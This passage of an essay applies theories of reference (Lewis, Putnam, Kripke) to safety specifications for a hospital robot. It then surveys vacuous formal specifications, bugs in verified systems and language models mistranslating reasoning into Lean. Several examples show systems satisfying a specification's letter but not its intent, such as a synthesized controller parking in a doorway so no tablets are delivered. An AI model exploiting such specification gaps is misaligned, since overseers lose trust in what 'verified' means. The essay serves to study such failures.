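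But people had words for cats and stones long before they had words for the properties of quarks. Lewis explains this by saying that other properties are natural to a lesser degree, which depends on how long a definition they need in terms of the fundamental ones. Cats need a long definition, but a random class needs a far longer one. As a toy measure, Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, suggests counting the connectives, such as "and" and "not", in the shortest definition. If having positive charge and having a mass of one kilogram are both fundamental, then the property of having both scores 1, because its definition uses one "and". Lower scores mean more natural properties, and we compare whole interpretations by adding up the scores of all the words. The definitions must use a fixed language with predicates only for fundamental properties, because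 otherwise we could make any random class look simple by inventing a word for it.

This measure has uses outside the theory of meaning, as Williams argued in *Eligibility and Inscrutability* (2005). Lewis held that the true laws belong to the theory that best combines fit with virtues such as simplicity, and he measured simplicity by the theory's length when stated in fundamental terms. If two physical theories fit every particular fact, but one contains a superfluous law about what atoms would do if they travelled faster than light, that theory is less simple and therefore worse. An interpretation is also a theory, whose data are what speakers say, so we can judge it in the same way.

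The view also matches how we describe past mistakes. Before Einstein, people believed that whether two events are simultaneous doesn't depend on the observer. We say that their beliefs about simultaneity were false, even though a clever interpreter could probably find some more complicated relation to interpret them as true beliefs about.

### "Green" and "grue"

To illustrate the balance with invented numbers, suppose that the shortest definitions of "green" and "blue" in fundamental terms have 10 connectives each. "Grue" means "(green and before t) or (blue and not before t)", which adds 4 connectives to their 20, for a total of 24. A random class has no short definition, so we have to describe its members one by one, which takes 500 connectives. An interpretation gains one point for each of the speakers' judgements that it makes true and loses one point for each connective.

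The first community has called 100 things "green", all before t. Four of them were grey things under a green lamp. The second community has applied a word of its own to 50 green things before t and to 50 blue things after t. For each community, the random class contains exactly the cases in which people have applied their word.

| Reading | Connectives | First community: true judgements | First community: score | Second community: true judgements | Second community: score |
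|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 10 | 96 | **86** | 50 | 40 |
| Grue | 24 | 96 | 72 | 100 | **76** |
| Random class | 500 | 100 | −400 | 100 | −400 |

In the first community, naturalness outweighs fit. The random class makes every judgement true, including the four about grey things, but it is so unnatural that green is easily the better interpretation. Nobody has used the word after t yet, so green and grue fit equally well, and green is better because it is more natural. In the second community, green is still more natural, but it makes half of what people say false, so grue is the better interpretation.

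The result depends on how many points we deduct for each connective. If we deducted four, grue would score 4 in the second community and green would score 10, so the speakers' word would mean green even though they all applied it to blue things after t. Lewis doesn't say what the correct deduction is.

In the ward, the swapped reading makes the same sentences true as the intended one, so only naturalness can distinguish them. "Patient" doesn't favor the intended reading, because it now stands for the carts, which are probably at least as natural a class as patients. But "Hit" now applies to a thing when the robot has hit *that thing's partner in the swap*. The obvious way to define this is to define hitting in full and then add a description of the pairing. In a richer language, most words would need a similar addition.

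Williams accepts this as a good reply to the permutation argument, but points out that it could fail if a swapped property happened to have another definition that is just as short. This might occur in a perfectly symmetrical universe, where each thing has a twin with matching properties, though we have little reason to think we live in one.

### Could our words refer to numbers?

Williams builds an unintended interpretation from scratch, rather than by modifying the intended one, using the proof that every consistent theory has a model. He starts with everything a community finds too obvious to question, and supposes that all of it could be true in a world with finitely many things. The proof then yields a model whose objects can be numbers. If the community believed only that there are dogs and that some things aren't dogs, we could use the numbers 0 and 1 and let "dog" apply only to 0.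 A realistic set of beliefs would need vastly more numbers, but we could still list which of them each word applies to. Suppose the complete list contains m connectives.

The size of m depends only on what the community believes, but the intended interpretation gets longer as the physics gets more complicated, because Lewis counts only the properties of fundamental physics as perfectly natural. A world could match ours from the quarks upwards but have quarks made of smaller particles, which are made of smaller ones again. Each extra layer lengthens the definition of "dog". With enough layers, the intended interpretation has more than m connectives, so Lewis's account favours the numerical one. The people in that world say exactly what we say, yet on this account their word "dog" doesn't refer to dogs. Williams calls such worlds *Pythagorean*. He sees no reason to assume that ours isn't one,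 since both lengths are enormous and nobody knows which is greater.

One reply is to accept perfectly natural properties at larger scales, wherever biologists or geologists find laws and causes. Extra layers of particles would then make no difference to what "dog" means. In 2005 Williams thought it embarrassing to add so much to our picture of the world just to solve a problem about meaning. By 2010 he argued that a theory of eligibility can be credible without appeal to fundamental properties. A causal constraint would also help, because numbers don't cause anyone to say "dog". Lewis wanted naturalness to answer Putnam without such a constraint, but we can use both. Williams's objection therefore seems strong if naturalness is the only constraint added to fit, but much weaker if it is one of several.

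### Secret meanings

Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, argues that Lewis didn't hold the view that philosophers attribute to him. Lewis's theory of language starts from conventions about whole sentences, such as the convention of saying "it's raining" only when it is. Assigning things to words is just a way of working out the right conditions for sentences. Naturalness matters mainly in Lewis's theory of thought. If Mary orders mushroom soup, her behaviour is compatible with wanting soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking. Lewis rules this out partly because that is a less natural thing to want. Schwarz suspects that common sense about what people want would rule it out anyway.

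The evidence supports Schwarz's reading. In his paper on Putnam, Lewis warns that it would be better to start with thoughts, and that he discusses language only to meet Putnam on Putnam's terms. But reference magnetism could be true even if Lewis didn't believe it, so another of Schwarz's objections matters more here. Suppose Schwarz introduces the word "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. The members of the administration form a much more natural class on their own. If naturalness counts for enough, "poiu" will mean only them, and nobody, including Schwarz, will know.

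The second community had the same problem when we increased the penalty for a connective. A defender of magnetism can reply that an explicit definition is part of how people use a word, so an interpretation that makes the definition false fits that use very badly. Engineers would need this reply to be right. If they write that Hit covers both striking a patient and pinning one against a wall, they don't want it to mean only striking just because striking is more natural.

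Schwarz has another explanation for cases that seem to support magnetism. When scientists discovered that whales are very different from herring and carp, people concluded that whales had never been fish. Schwarz says this is because competent speakers already use "fish" to mean something like "member of the most natural class that includes these examples". Nobody uses "bachelor" that way, and we couldn't discover that a man isn't a bachelor by examining his hidden features. On this account, speakers decide whether hidden similarities affect what a word means, which would help people who write specifications.

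### "There is" and "for all"

Even if naturalness fixes what our predicates mean, it may not fix what quantifiers like "there is" mean. Sud, in *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*, treats "there is" as a rule that takes a property and returns the claim that something has it. He assumes that our language can't express every claim. A language without words for knowledge, for example, couldn't express the claim that a particular person knows that grass is green, and ours presumably has gaps too. Let p be a claim we can't express, and consider the property that everything has if p is true and nothing has if p is false. None of our predicates expresses this property, because if one did, we could express p by applying that predicate to anything.

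We can now change the rule for "there is" so that, when applied to this one property, it returns the claim that monkeys fly. None of our sentences applies "there is" to that property, so every sentence keeps its truth conditions. The names and predicates also keep their meanings, so the naturalness of those meanings cannot count against the altered rule. Sud concludes that anyone who answers Putnam with natural predicates should accept, as the philosopher Theodore Sider does, that some meanings for logical words are more natural than others. In another of Sud's constructions, a predicate true of nothing, such as "non-self-identical", acquires a perfectly natural but unintended meaning, while changes to the logical words preserve every sentence's truth conditions.

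Changing a quantifier without changing any truth conditions wouldn't make a specification permit anything new. A quantifier that skips some objects is more worrying. Williams notes that wanting there to be no suffering at all is very different from wanting there to be none within some restricted range. In the ward example, if "for all x" ranged over everything except Ben, it would protect Ana but not him.

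### Why naturalness, and how would we know?

If Lewis is right, the ancient Romans' words had their referents partly because of mass, charge and other properties that no Roman had heard of. It isn't obvious why such properties should affect what Latin words refer to. Williams describes the blunt answer that we should accept a theory of reference if it gives the right results, and that this one does. He then considers a challenge from Hartry Field, similar to Dasgupta's about greference, in which permuted properties replace natural ones. Field thinks our use of the ordinary relation is ultimately a convention, like driving on the left. Williams replies that some conventions are better than others. A country could have everyone change sides of the road at midday, but this would be needlessly complicated and dangerous, and a theory of meaning based on permuted properties is needlessly complicated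 too.

It is also unclear how anyone could know where the natural boundaries lie. Our words could still refer without that knowledge, just as Luke could refer to Peano without knowing the history of the name, and a Roman could refer to cats without knowing any physics. But we couldn't use naturalness to check an interpretation. Nobody has defined "cat" in terms of quarks, so nobody can compute the real scores in a table like the one above. Reference magnetism might explain why "patient" means what it does, but an engineer who wasn't sure what it meant couldn't find out by measuring definitions.

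### Harm and honesty

Safety specifications use words like "harm" and "honest". For naturalness to favor the intended reading of "harm" over the readings in Putnam's argument, harm only has to be more natural than, say, "harm to the partner of" or a random list of events, even if it isn't especially natural. That seems very likely, unless Williams's worry about numbers is justified.

Rival interpretations that are closer to the intended meaning are harder to exclude. "Harm" might mean damage to the body, a setback to somebody's interests, or whatever the hospital's incident form counts as harm. Damage to the body probably has the shortest definition, but it fits badly with how we use the word, because surgeons damage tissue to help people and humiliation can harm a patient without injuring them. Similarly, an honest speaker might be one who says only what they believe, or one who never tries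 to mislead. Somebody who misleads you with a carefully chosen truth can meet the first definition but not the second. Neither definition seems clearly more natural, so naturalness gives us little help choosing between them.

In a thought experiment called *Moral Twin Earth*, the inhabitants of another planet use the word "wrong" much as we do, to criticise each other and to decide what not to do, but different properties lead them to apply it. Suppose we call an act wrong because it has bad consequences, while they call it wrong because it breaks certain duties. On a causal theory of reference, as *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* explains, "wrong" would then refer to one property here and another there. If we say that lying to save a life isn't wrong, and they say that it is, we could both be right. But it seems obvious that we would be disagreeing. In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral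 Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons use the case against Richard Boyd's account of moral language, and defend the case against a critic who considers our intuitions about it unreliable.

Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson answer the argument with reference magnetism. If some moral property is natural enough, both communities' words will refer to it despite their different habits, just as "green" meant green despite four mistakes. The two communities then disagree about a single property, and at least one has made many errors. Dunaway and McPherson think this also explains why moral words keep the same reference across large differences in use when many descriptive words don't. Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, explains the same stability without Lewis's kind of naturalness, by combining a theory of how thoughts get their content with assumptions about what is actually right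 and wrong.

Matti Eklund doubts that naturalness can settle which normative concept to use. In *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, he considers "conflicting alternatives", which are concepts that play the same role in guiding action but ascribe different properties. Suppose another community has such an alternative to our "ought". If we ask which concept we ought to use, the answer seems to be ours, but if they ask the same question using their word, the answer seems to be theirs. Eklund argues that even if our concept is more natural, this doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to act on it. If magnetism makes both words refer to the same property, the two concepts aren't conflicting alternatives. But that requires moral properties to be natural enough, and it is hard to see how a long chain of definitions from mass and charge could show that they are.

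Suppose two hospitals use the same specification, "the robot must not harm patients". One counts only physical injuries as harm, and the other also counts humiliation. If harm is natural enough to outweigh how each hospital uses the word, the sentence means the same in both, and the staff of at least one hospital are wrong about what they have required. That would protect the specification from the staff's mistakes, but it could also forbid things they wanted to allow. If harm isn't that natural, the sentence may mean different things in the two hospitals, or have no settled meaning in cases such as humiliation, and the staff have to decide those cases themselves. The second outcome seems more likely to me, because people disagree so much about harm and we have little reason to think it has a short definition. Engineers should write down the disputed cases either way, because they can't tell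 which outcome they are in.

Reference magnetism is also only a theory of what words mean. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) imagines a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows all the moral facts, both in our sense and in the inhabitants' sense, and still has to decide which to consult before acting. A robot can depart from its specification in a simpler way. Even if "Patient" refers to patients because they are a natural class, a robot whose camera identifies patients by their wristbands may still avoid a cart and run into Ana. Whether learning systems tend to pick up the more natural property is an empirical question about how they learn, which a theory of reference doesn't answer.

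## Which unintended readings would change what a system does?

Suppose neither causes nor naturalness can fix what "Patient" stands for, so that a reading on which it stands for the carts is as good as any other. A robot with orders not to hit patients still would not protect the carts and run into Ana as a result, because the swapped reading also changes what "Hit" stands for, and the two changes cancel out.

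### The swapped robot

The swap exchanges Ana with c1 and Ben with c2. We can compare a run in which the robot hits only c1 with a run in which it hits only Ana.

| The robot hits | Intended reading | Swapped reading | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | Patient = {Ana, Ben}, Hit = {c1} | Patient = {c1, c2}, Hit = {Ana} | true on both |
| Ana | Patient = {Ana, Ben}, Hit = {Ana} | Patient = {c1, c2}, Hit = {c1} | false on both |

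When the robot hits Ana, "Hit" stands for {c1} on the swapped reading. c1 also counts as a patient on that reading, so the robot has still broken the rule.

The same holds for all sixteen sets of things the robot could hit. Let H be one of these sets and π the swap. On the intended reading, the specification is true when H and {Ana, Ben} have no member in common. On the swapped reading, it is true when π(H) and π({Ana, Ben}) have no member in common, which is the same condition because π is one-to-one. Both readings therefore allow the robot to hit nothing, c1, c2 or both carts, and forbid everything else.

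We could build a robot that uses the swapped reading. Its software would label the carts "Patient" and record "Hit(c1)" whenever the robot struck Ana. To keep "Patient" and "Hit" from applying to the same object, the robot would have to steer around Ana and Ben.

Putnam proved a general version of this in the *Appendix* (2012) to the online edition of his 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History*. In the proof, an interpretation gives each predicate an extension in every possible world. If some predicate is true of some things but not others in at least one world, then a second, different interpretation makes the same sentences true in every world. Putnam constructs it one world at a time. In each world where some predicate is true of some things but not others, he picks a permutation of the objects that changes that predicate's extension. He leaves the interpretation unchanged in the other worlds.

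If the possible worlds are the states a robot could bring about, the two interpretations allow the same states. A verifier proves that a program never leaves the set of allowed states, a planner searches for actions that stay inside it, and a probabilistic guarantee limits the chance of leaving it. All three depend on the interpretation only through this set, so they must give the same results under both. Putnam was writing about language in general, and this conclusion about robots is inferred from his theorem rather than one he drew himself.

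Choosing a separate permutation for each state can make a system seem to break a rule that follows one object through time. For example, a rule might forbid moving anyone in the afternoon who was sedated that morning. Suppose the nurses sedate Ana in the morning and the robot moves only c1 in the afternoon, which the rule allows. If we apply the swap to the afternoon alone, "Moved" stands for {Ana}, and the robot seems to have broken the rule. To avoid this, we can treat the whole day as one state, with predicates such as "moved at time t", and use a single permutation.

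Objects that exist in some states but not others raise the difficulty McGee pointed out. *The price of inscrutability* (Williams 2008) considers two cases. If one permutation is used for all states, a name may stand for something that doesn't exist in a given state. If each state has its own permutation, the name may stand for different things in different states. Williams finds both results odd but not impossible, and shows that whole sentences can still keep their truth conditions. The robot's instructions would therefore permit the same conduct.

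### Reasons and inferences

*Radical parochialism about reference* (Gamester and Williams, 2022) discusses a similar claim about people. In its example, Sally intends to trip up Sue. On a permuted reading, she intends to "trip\*" somebody else, where tripping\* a person means tripping up that person's partner under the permutation. The same event fulfils the intention on either reading, and "Sue still ends up on the ground". The permuted reading works just as well for predicting what Sally will do.

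Gamester and Williams think a permuted reading can fail if we want more than predictions. Suppose Sally eats a sandwich because it is delicious. On a permuted reading, she eats it because some unrelated object is the partner of something delicious. That fact holds in exactly the same circumstances, but it is no reason to eat a sandwich. Jackman (1996) similarly objects that many permuted theories of meaning won't be psychologically adequate, because a theory of what people's sentences mean also has to fit the beliefs and desires we attribute to them.

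These objections seem right about people, and they would matter to a hospital that wanted its robot to avoid Ana for her sake. But a specification only has to separate allowed runs from disallowed ones. Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, quotes Donald Davidson's view that the function of reference is "exhausted in stating the truth-conditions for sentences". Even if Davidson was wrong about human language, this is close to what a verifier needs from the symbols in a specification.

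Williams (2008) raises a more technical worry. We can splice two permuted readings together so that "Billy" refers to the Taj Mahal when somebody writes it and to the Great Wall of China when somebody reads it. If only the truth conditions of sentences constrain reference, nothing rules out the spliced reading either. Williams argues that the inference "Annie is female; Jen is female; so Annie and Jen are female" is good reasoning only if the words keep their reference from the premises to the conclusion. Somebody who accepts extreme indeterminacy can't say that they determinately do, and Williams thinks this consequence is unacceptable.

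The spliced reading is no reason to distrust verifiers, even when a proof about a robot has thousands of steps. Every sentence keeps its usual truth conditions at every step, so if the premises are true, the conclusion is true and the robot stays within the allowed states. Williams's argument concerns whether a reasoner is entitled to draw the conclusion. It gives us a reason to reject extreme indeterminacy, but it doesn't show how the robot could hurt Ana.

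A swap that leaves out a word can change what the system does. If we reinterpret "Hit" but not "Patient", the specification is true when π(H) and {Ana, Ben} have no member in common, that is, when the robot has hit neither cart. The specification then allows the robot to hit both patients. This could happen by accident if engineers took the robot built on the swapped reading and added a rule that it must not hit anything sedated, giving "Sedated" its ordinary meaning. If the robot hit Ana while she was sedated, its software would write "Hit(c1)", and the new rule would be satisfied because c1 isn't sedated.

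W. V. Quine argued that different translations of a language could fit everything its speakers do. In the comments on the forum post *AI alignment as a translation problem*, its writer decided that Quine's argument had no tangible relationship to alignment, except to confirm that nobody can be completely certain a system is safe, and removed it from the post. That conclusion seems right for complete permutations but hasty for readings that agree only on the cases people have met so far.

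### Eight meanings of "harm"

Suppose the hospital wants its robot to hand out tablets, which will sometimes involve touching people. Its engineers replace the rule about hitting with one about harm. They list five kinds of contact with a patient's upper arm, in order of force: a brush, a nudge, a bump, a shove and a crash. The hospital has records of only two. Brushes have hurt nobody, and a crash broke somebody's arm. The new specification is:

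*for all x, if Performed(x) then not Harmful(x)*

"Performed" stands for the kinds of contact the robot makes with patients. We keep the intended meaning of every other word and vary only the extension of "Harmful", which must still include the crash and exclude the brush. It can include or exclude each of the nudge, the bump and the shove, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 extensions fit the record.

The engineers can reduce this number with an axiom that greater force is never less harmful:

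*for all x and y, if Harmful(x) and Stronger(y, x), then Harmful(y)*

This excludes, for example, the reading on which a nudge is harmful but a bump isn't. Four readings remain:

| Unrecorded contacts that count as harmful | Unrecorded contacts the robot may make |
|---|---|
| none | nudge, bump, shove |
| shove | nudge, bump |
| bump, shove | nudge |
| nudge, bump, shove | none |

These readings agree on every recorded case, but Ana would feel the difference between them.

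For n unrecorded kinds of contact, the axiom reduces the number of readings from 2ⁿ to n + 1. It also implies that if a doctor rules a bump harmless, a nudge is harmless too, which leaves only the shove undecided. With the axiom, engineers could settle a thousand grades of force with ten rulings instead of a thousand, by always asking about the middle of the remaining range.

The axiom has to be true, though. A light touch on a fresh burn can do more damage than a firm push on a healthy arm. If the list included contacts with different parts of the body, the axiom might exclude the intended reading and leave only wrong ones.

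A cautious robot could avoid everything that any of the four readings counts as harmful. That would be safe if the intended reading is among them, but the robot could only brush against people, so it couldn't nudge a sleeping patient's arm when it was time for tablets. Hardware limits can also make a difference between readings irrelevant. If the motors are too weak to shove anyone, the readings in the first two rows of the table lead to the same behavior.

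Two readings can therefore lead to different conduct only if the robot can bring about a state that one allows and the other forbids. We can describe such a state for the readings in the table and ask a doctor about it, but there is no such state for the complete swap in the ward.

### When "stronger" varies too

The axiom narrows down "Harmful" only because "Stronger" keeps its meaning. Suppose the hospital has measured a brush as the weakest contact and a crash as the strongest, but has never compared the three in between. If we let "Stronger" vary for those three, all eight readings of "Harmful" are possible again, because we can always rank the contacts we have called harmful above the others. For instance, we can call the nudge harmful and the bump and shove harmless, and read "Stronger" so that the nudge ranks above both. The axiom is true on this reading, and the robot may shove Ana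 but not nudge her.

If we look only at "Harmful" and "Stronger", this structure is isomorphic to one in which the shove is the only harmful contact of the three and "Stronger" has its intended meaning. But the two structures permit different actions, because we didn't adjust "Performed" to match. If we did, the robot would again be allowed to nudge and bump Ana but not to shove her. A permutation leaves the robot's conduct unchanged only if it also applies to the words for what the robot does.

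In practice, an engineer can use a force gauge to keep the meaning of "Stronger" fixed. Causal constraints on reference are useful here even if they don't rule out every permutation. They only need to prevent some words from changing reference while others keep theirs.

### Plus and quus

The undecided meaning of "harm" is a version of a puzzle that Kripke published in 1982, in a book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* describes a person who has never dealt with a number larger than 57. Everyone has some limit like this, because there are infinitely many numbers and a person can only deal with finitely many. The function *quus* gives the same answers as plus for numbers up to 57, but gives 5 if either number is larger, so every sum this person has done fits both functions. When they work out 68 + 57, we expect the answer 125.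 A sceptic asks what makes it true that they meant plus all along, and not quus, in which case the answer should be 5.

The brush and the crash are like the sums this person has already done, and the shove is like 68 + 57. "Grue" follows the same pattern, with a date in place of a number. The encyclopedia also reports Paul Boghossian's observation that such arguments rely only on features of content, so they should apply to anything that has content, mental or not. So if these arguments work at all, they also apply to the symbols in a specification.

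According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke presented the sceptic's argument as it had struck him, without endorsing it. Taken at face value, the argument implies that nobody means anything by their words. Lawson (2025) says in *Kripkenstein's Monster* that this obviously can't be right, though the paradox still troubles philosophers.

An axiom of arithmetic can exclude quus. Under this axiom, adding the successor of y to x gives the successor of x + y. Since 57 quus 57 is 114, the axiom requires 57 quus 58 to be 115, but 57 quus 58 is 5. The sceptic can then ask what "successor" means for numbers nobody has reached, as we asked what "Stronger" means for contacts nobody has compared.

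Unlike the person adding in Kripke's example, engineers don't have to establish what "harm" meant all along, because the hospital can decide today whether a shove counts as harm. Each decision adds only one more case to a finite record, but a robot on a small ward may not need many cases.

Putnam's operational constraints leave room for this problem. His valuation OP fixes each observational word only for things and events that people can observe, so the word could apply in different ways to everything else. When Putnam discusses measurements, he is stricter and counts only the facts that somebody will register, not those that somebody could have registered if things had gone differently. This restriction is especially awkward for safety rules, which mostly concern events that everybody hopes to prevent. If the robot never shoves anyone, nobody will record whether its shoves do harm. Putnam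 had no need to distinguish this kind of freedom from permutations, because either would show that use does not fix reference, but the distinction matters to anyone who has to share a ward with the robot.

### Four kinds of slack

A specification can leave something open in at least four ways:

| Source of slack | Can conduct differ? | What would remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Permuting every symbol in every state | No, because the same states are allowed | A constraint on reference, though safe conduct doesn't require one |
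| Non-isomorphic models in which all the same sentences are true | No, if the specification is one of those sentences | A description of a finite domain, or in some cases second-order logic with full semantics |
| Axioms too weak to exclude bad outcomes | Yes, even if every word has its intended meaning | The missing axioms |
| Readings that agree on finite data | Yes, in cases outside the data | Rulings on those cases, or axioms whose other words have fixed meanings |

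The entry for non-isomorphic models depends on the words "all the same sentences". Suppose a rule requires the robot to let go of Ana's arm at some numbered time step, and the robot never does. The rule is then false on the intended reading and in any structure where exactly the same sentences are true. But suppose a reading only has to agree with an endless log that records "not released" at steps 0, 1, 2 and so on. By compactness, there is a model that agrees with every entry and contains a non-standard number c at which the robot lets go. The rule is true in this model although the robot never releases Ana, so even an infinite record can leave a harmful reading open. A deadline such as "within 100 steps" prevents this, because the rule then concerns only steps 0 to 100, all of which the log covers.

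Weak axioms and finite data can allow the same injury for different reasons. If the rule forbids only hitting, the robot can still push a cart into Ana, and the engineers need to add a condition. If the rule forbids harm and nobody has decided whether a shove is harmful, they need to decide. Adding "the robot must not injure patients" would only raise the same question about the word "injure". Labelled examples for training a classifier are also finite, so they leave the same kind of question open. Rulings about shoves, however many there are, won't help if the rule doesn't cover pushing a cart.

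## How do proved specifications come to say the wrong thing?

A robot can be correctly proved never to hit a patient and still be free to push a cart into one, because its specification omits collisions between patients and the objects the robot moves.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows which mistakes of this kind a proof will expose. Its example is the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a highest value somewhere in the set. (On the real line, the numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive are a compact set.) The paper gives three versions in Lean, a language for mathematics that a computer can check:

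- The set K isn't empty, and some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. This is the intended theorem.
- The same, but without the condition that K isn't empty. This is false, because an empty set contains no x at all.
- K isn't empty, and for every y in K, some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x). This is trivially true, since x can be y itself.

Lean accepts all three as well-formed. Nobody can prove the version without the condition on K, so whoever tries will probably notice the mistake. The version with the quantifiers swapped has a one-line proof that gives no sign of the mistake. Checking proofs therefore tends to catch mistakes that make a statement too strong and miss those that make it too weak.

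### Conditions that nothing meets

A general statement is *vacuously true* if nothing meets its condition, as the robot's rule was when the extension of Patient was empty.

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, caught a language model producing a vacuous statement. They gave it a deliberately wrong step of reasoning: 3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The model, Kimina, specialises in translating mathematics into Lean, and its translation amounted to:

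*for every natural number x, if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51*

The powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, so no natural number x satisfies 3ˣ = 5. The statement is therefore true whatever its conclusion, even with 52 in place of 51, or with "0 = 1". When Cornish and colleagues gave Kimina the correct step, with 45 in place of 51, Kimina let x be a real number, as it should have.

A condition can also be wrong in only some cases. *VERINA* (2025), a set of tasks for testing whether language models can write verified programs, includes a task whose inputs are a list of numbers and a number k, which can be at most the number of different values in the list. A model wrote a condition requiring k to be less than that number. The list [4, 4, 9] has two different values, so k = 2 should be allowed, but the model's condition excludes it. A program could therefore return anything for that input without violating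 the specification.

### Missing conditions

In symbols, the earlier sorting specification was:

*for all i and j, if i < j, then out[i] ≤ out[j]*

A specification for sorting might require only that, whenever position i comes before position j in the output, the value at i is no greater than the value at j. The empty list meets this requirement vacuously, because it has no positions i and j. Also requiring the output to have the same values as the input does not fully fix the specification. If the input is [3, 1, 3], the output [1, 3] is in order and has the same values, but it is missing one of the 3s.

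| What the specification requires | An output it allows |
|---|---|
| increasing order | [ ] |
| increasing order, same set of values | [1, 3] |
| increasing order, same set of values, same length | [1, 1, 3] |
| increasing order, each value as often as in the input | [1, 3, 3] only |

A condition's name can suggest that it requires more than it does. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that should return the largest number in a list. Its specification requires the result to satisfy a condition called MaxCorrect, which is defined to require only that the result not be negative. A program that returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7] therefore passes. Jackson's readers, who guess what a term means from its name, would see nothing wrong with the specification.

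### The robot in the doorway

Instead of writing a controller and then verifying it, engineers can have a program called a synthesizer construct one from the specification. No controller can deliver tablets through a doorway that is always blocked, so the engineers include an assumption about the environment:

*if the doorway is clear again and again, then tablets arrive again and again*

In temporal logic, where □ means "at all times" and ◇ means "now or at some later time", this is □◇Clear → □◇Delivered. Three controllers fare as follows:

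| What the robot does | Clear again and again? | Delivered again and again? | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| drives through whenever it can | yes | yes | true |
| waits in the corridor | yes | no | false |
| parks in the doorway | no | no | true |

The robot makes the assumption false by parking in the doorway. This makes the whole conditional true, even though Ana gets no tablets. A synthesizer that looks for any correct controller can return this one, which is also the simplest of the three.

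The condition here can be satisfied, unlike the one in Kimina's theorem, but the robot's actions make it false, so checking the specification for contradictions wouldn't reveal the problem. The engineers could instead assume something about the staff, such as that nobody leaves a bed in the doorway, but a robot strong enough to push a bed can make that false too. A better repair is to require that, whatever state the robot has brought about, the staff can still make the assumption true while this controller is running. This rules out the parked robot but still allows one that delivers the tablets once a year, because "again and again" sets no deadline.

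### Bugs in verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found in three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. Two were in specifications, three in the verification tools, and eleven in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk.

One of the systems, IronFleet, keeps copies of a service on several machines. Clients resend requests that seem to have been lost, so the service has to recognise repeats. Otherwise, a single request to add 1 to a counter might add 2. IronFleet did recognise repeats, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't regard recognising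 repeats as part of the correctness property they were proving, and they added a comment to the code to make this clear. Whether or not the omission counts as a bug, anyone who expected the proof to cover repeated requests would have been wrong.

The other specification bug was a vacuous check in a system called Chapar. A test program was supposed to confirm that anyone who could see a post announcing a new photo could also see the photo. Instead, it checked that a post reading "Uploaded" wasn't empty.

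Several of the eleven bugs in the connecting code resemble the robot in the doorway, except that the assumption was already false without any action by a controller. Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. The theorem was still true, but it applied only to reliable networks. A fault in IronFleet's build tool meant that if the prover crashed, the tool reported any program as verified, even one that asserted a falsehood.

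In more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the verified protocols themselves, although mature unverified systems have many. Three research prototypes are too few to estimate how often specifications are wrong, but the results suggest that verification worked well on the parts it covered and that the remaining bugs were at the boundaries of those parts.

### Translations by language models

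Language models now write many formal statements, and they tend to correct mistakes when they should only translate. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs by translating each step into Lean, with instructions to keep the student's meaning, including any mistakes. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In twelve of these cases, the student had made a small slip, such as multiplying two matrices whose sizes didn't match, and the system corrected it because the Lean version wouldn't compile otherwise.

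Cornish and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. They took 12,784 correct reasoning steps, altered each one to make it wrong, and had eight language models translate both versions. A prover then tried to prove or refute every translation. All four models with special training in formalization often turned wrong steps into provable statements, and those that handled correct steps best did so most often. Cornish and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of training models to produce provable Lean statements. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7, did so much less often.

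*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects results from other studies. One agent got 89.5 per cent of its Lean translations of graduate-level mathematics to compile, but only 60.5 per cent were faithful. Models that described existing software in TLA+, a language for specifying systems, scored near 100 per cent on syntax and about 46 per cent on agreement with the actual code. When researchers asked Claude to describe a particular implementation of the Raft protocol, it returned more or less the specification in the original Raft paper. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, which gives them a motive to stress how difficult specifications are, though the figures aren't their own.

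Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to repeat an earlier team's method of generating Python programs by way of the verifier Dafny. On a standard set of programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the results. Only 1.9 per cent of the accepted programs contained a requirement on the output that referred to a separately defined condition, and nearly 95 per cent had no requirement on the output at all. For most of these programs, "verified" therefore meant roughly that the program was well-formed and would terminate. The example in the earlier team's prompt had no requirement on the output either, so the result doesn't show that the model can't write specifications.

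### Open problems with easier versions

In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI prover made by the company Harmonic, proved a Lean version of problem 124 on a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. The problem starts with a list of whole numbers, each at least 3, for which the sum of 1/(d − 1) over every d in the list is at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be written as a sum of powers of the numbers in the list, using each power of each number at most once.

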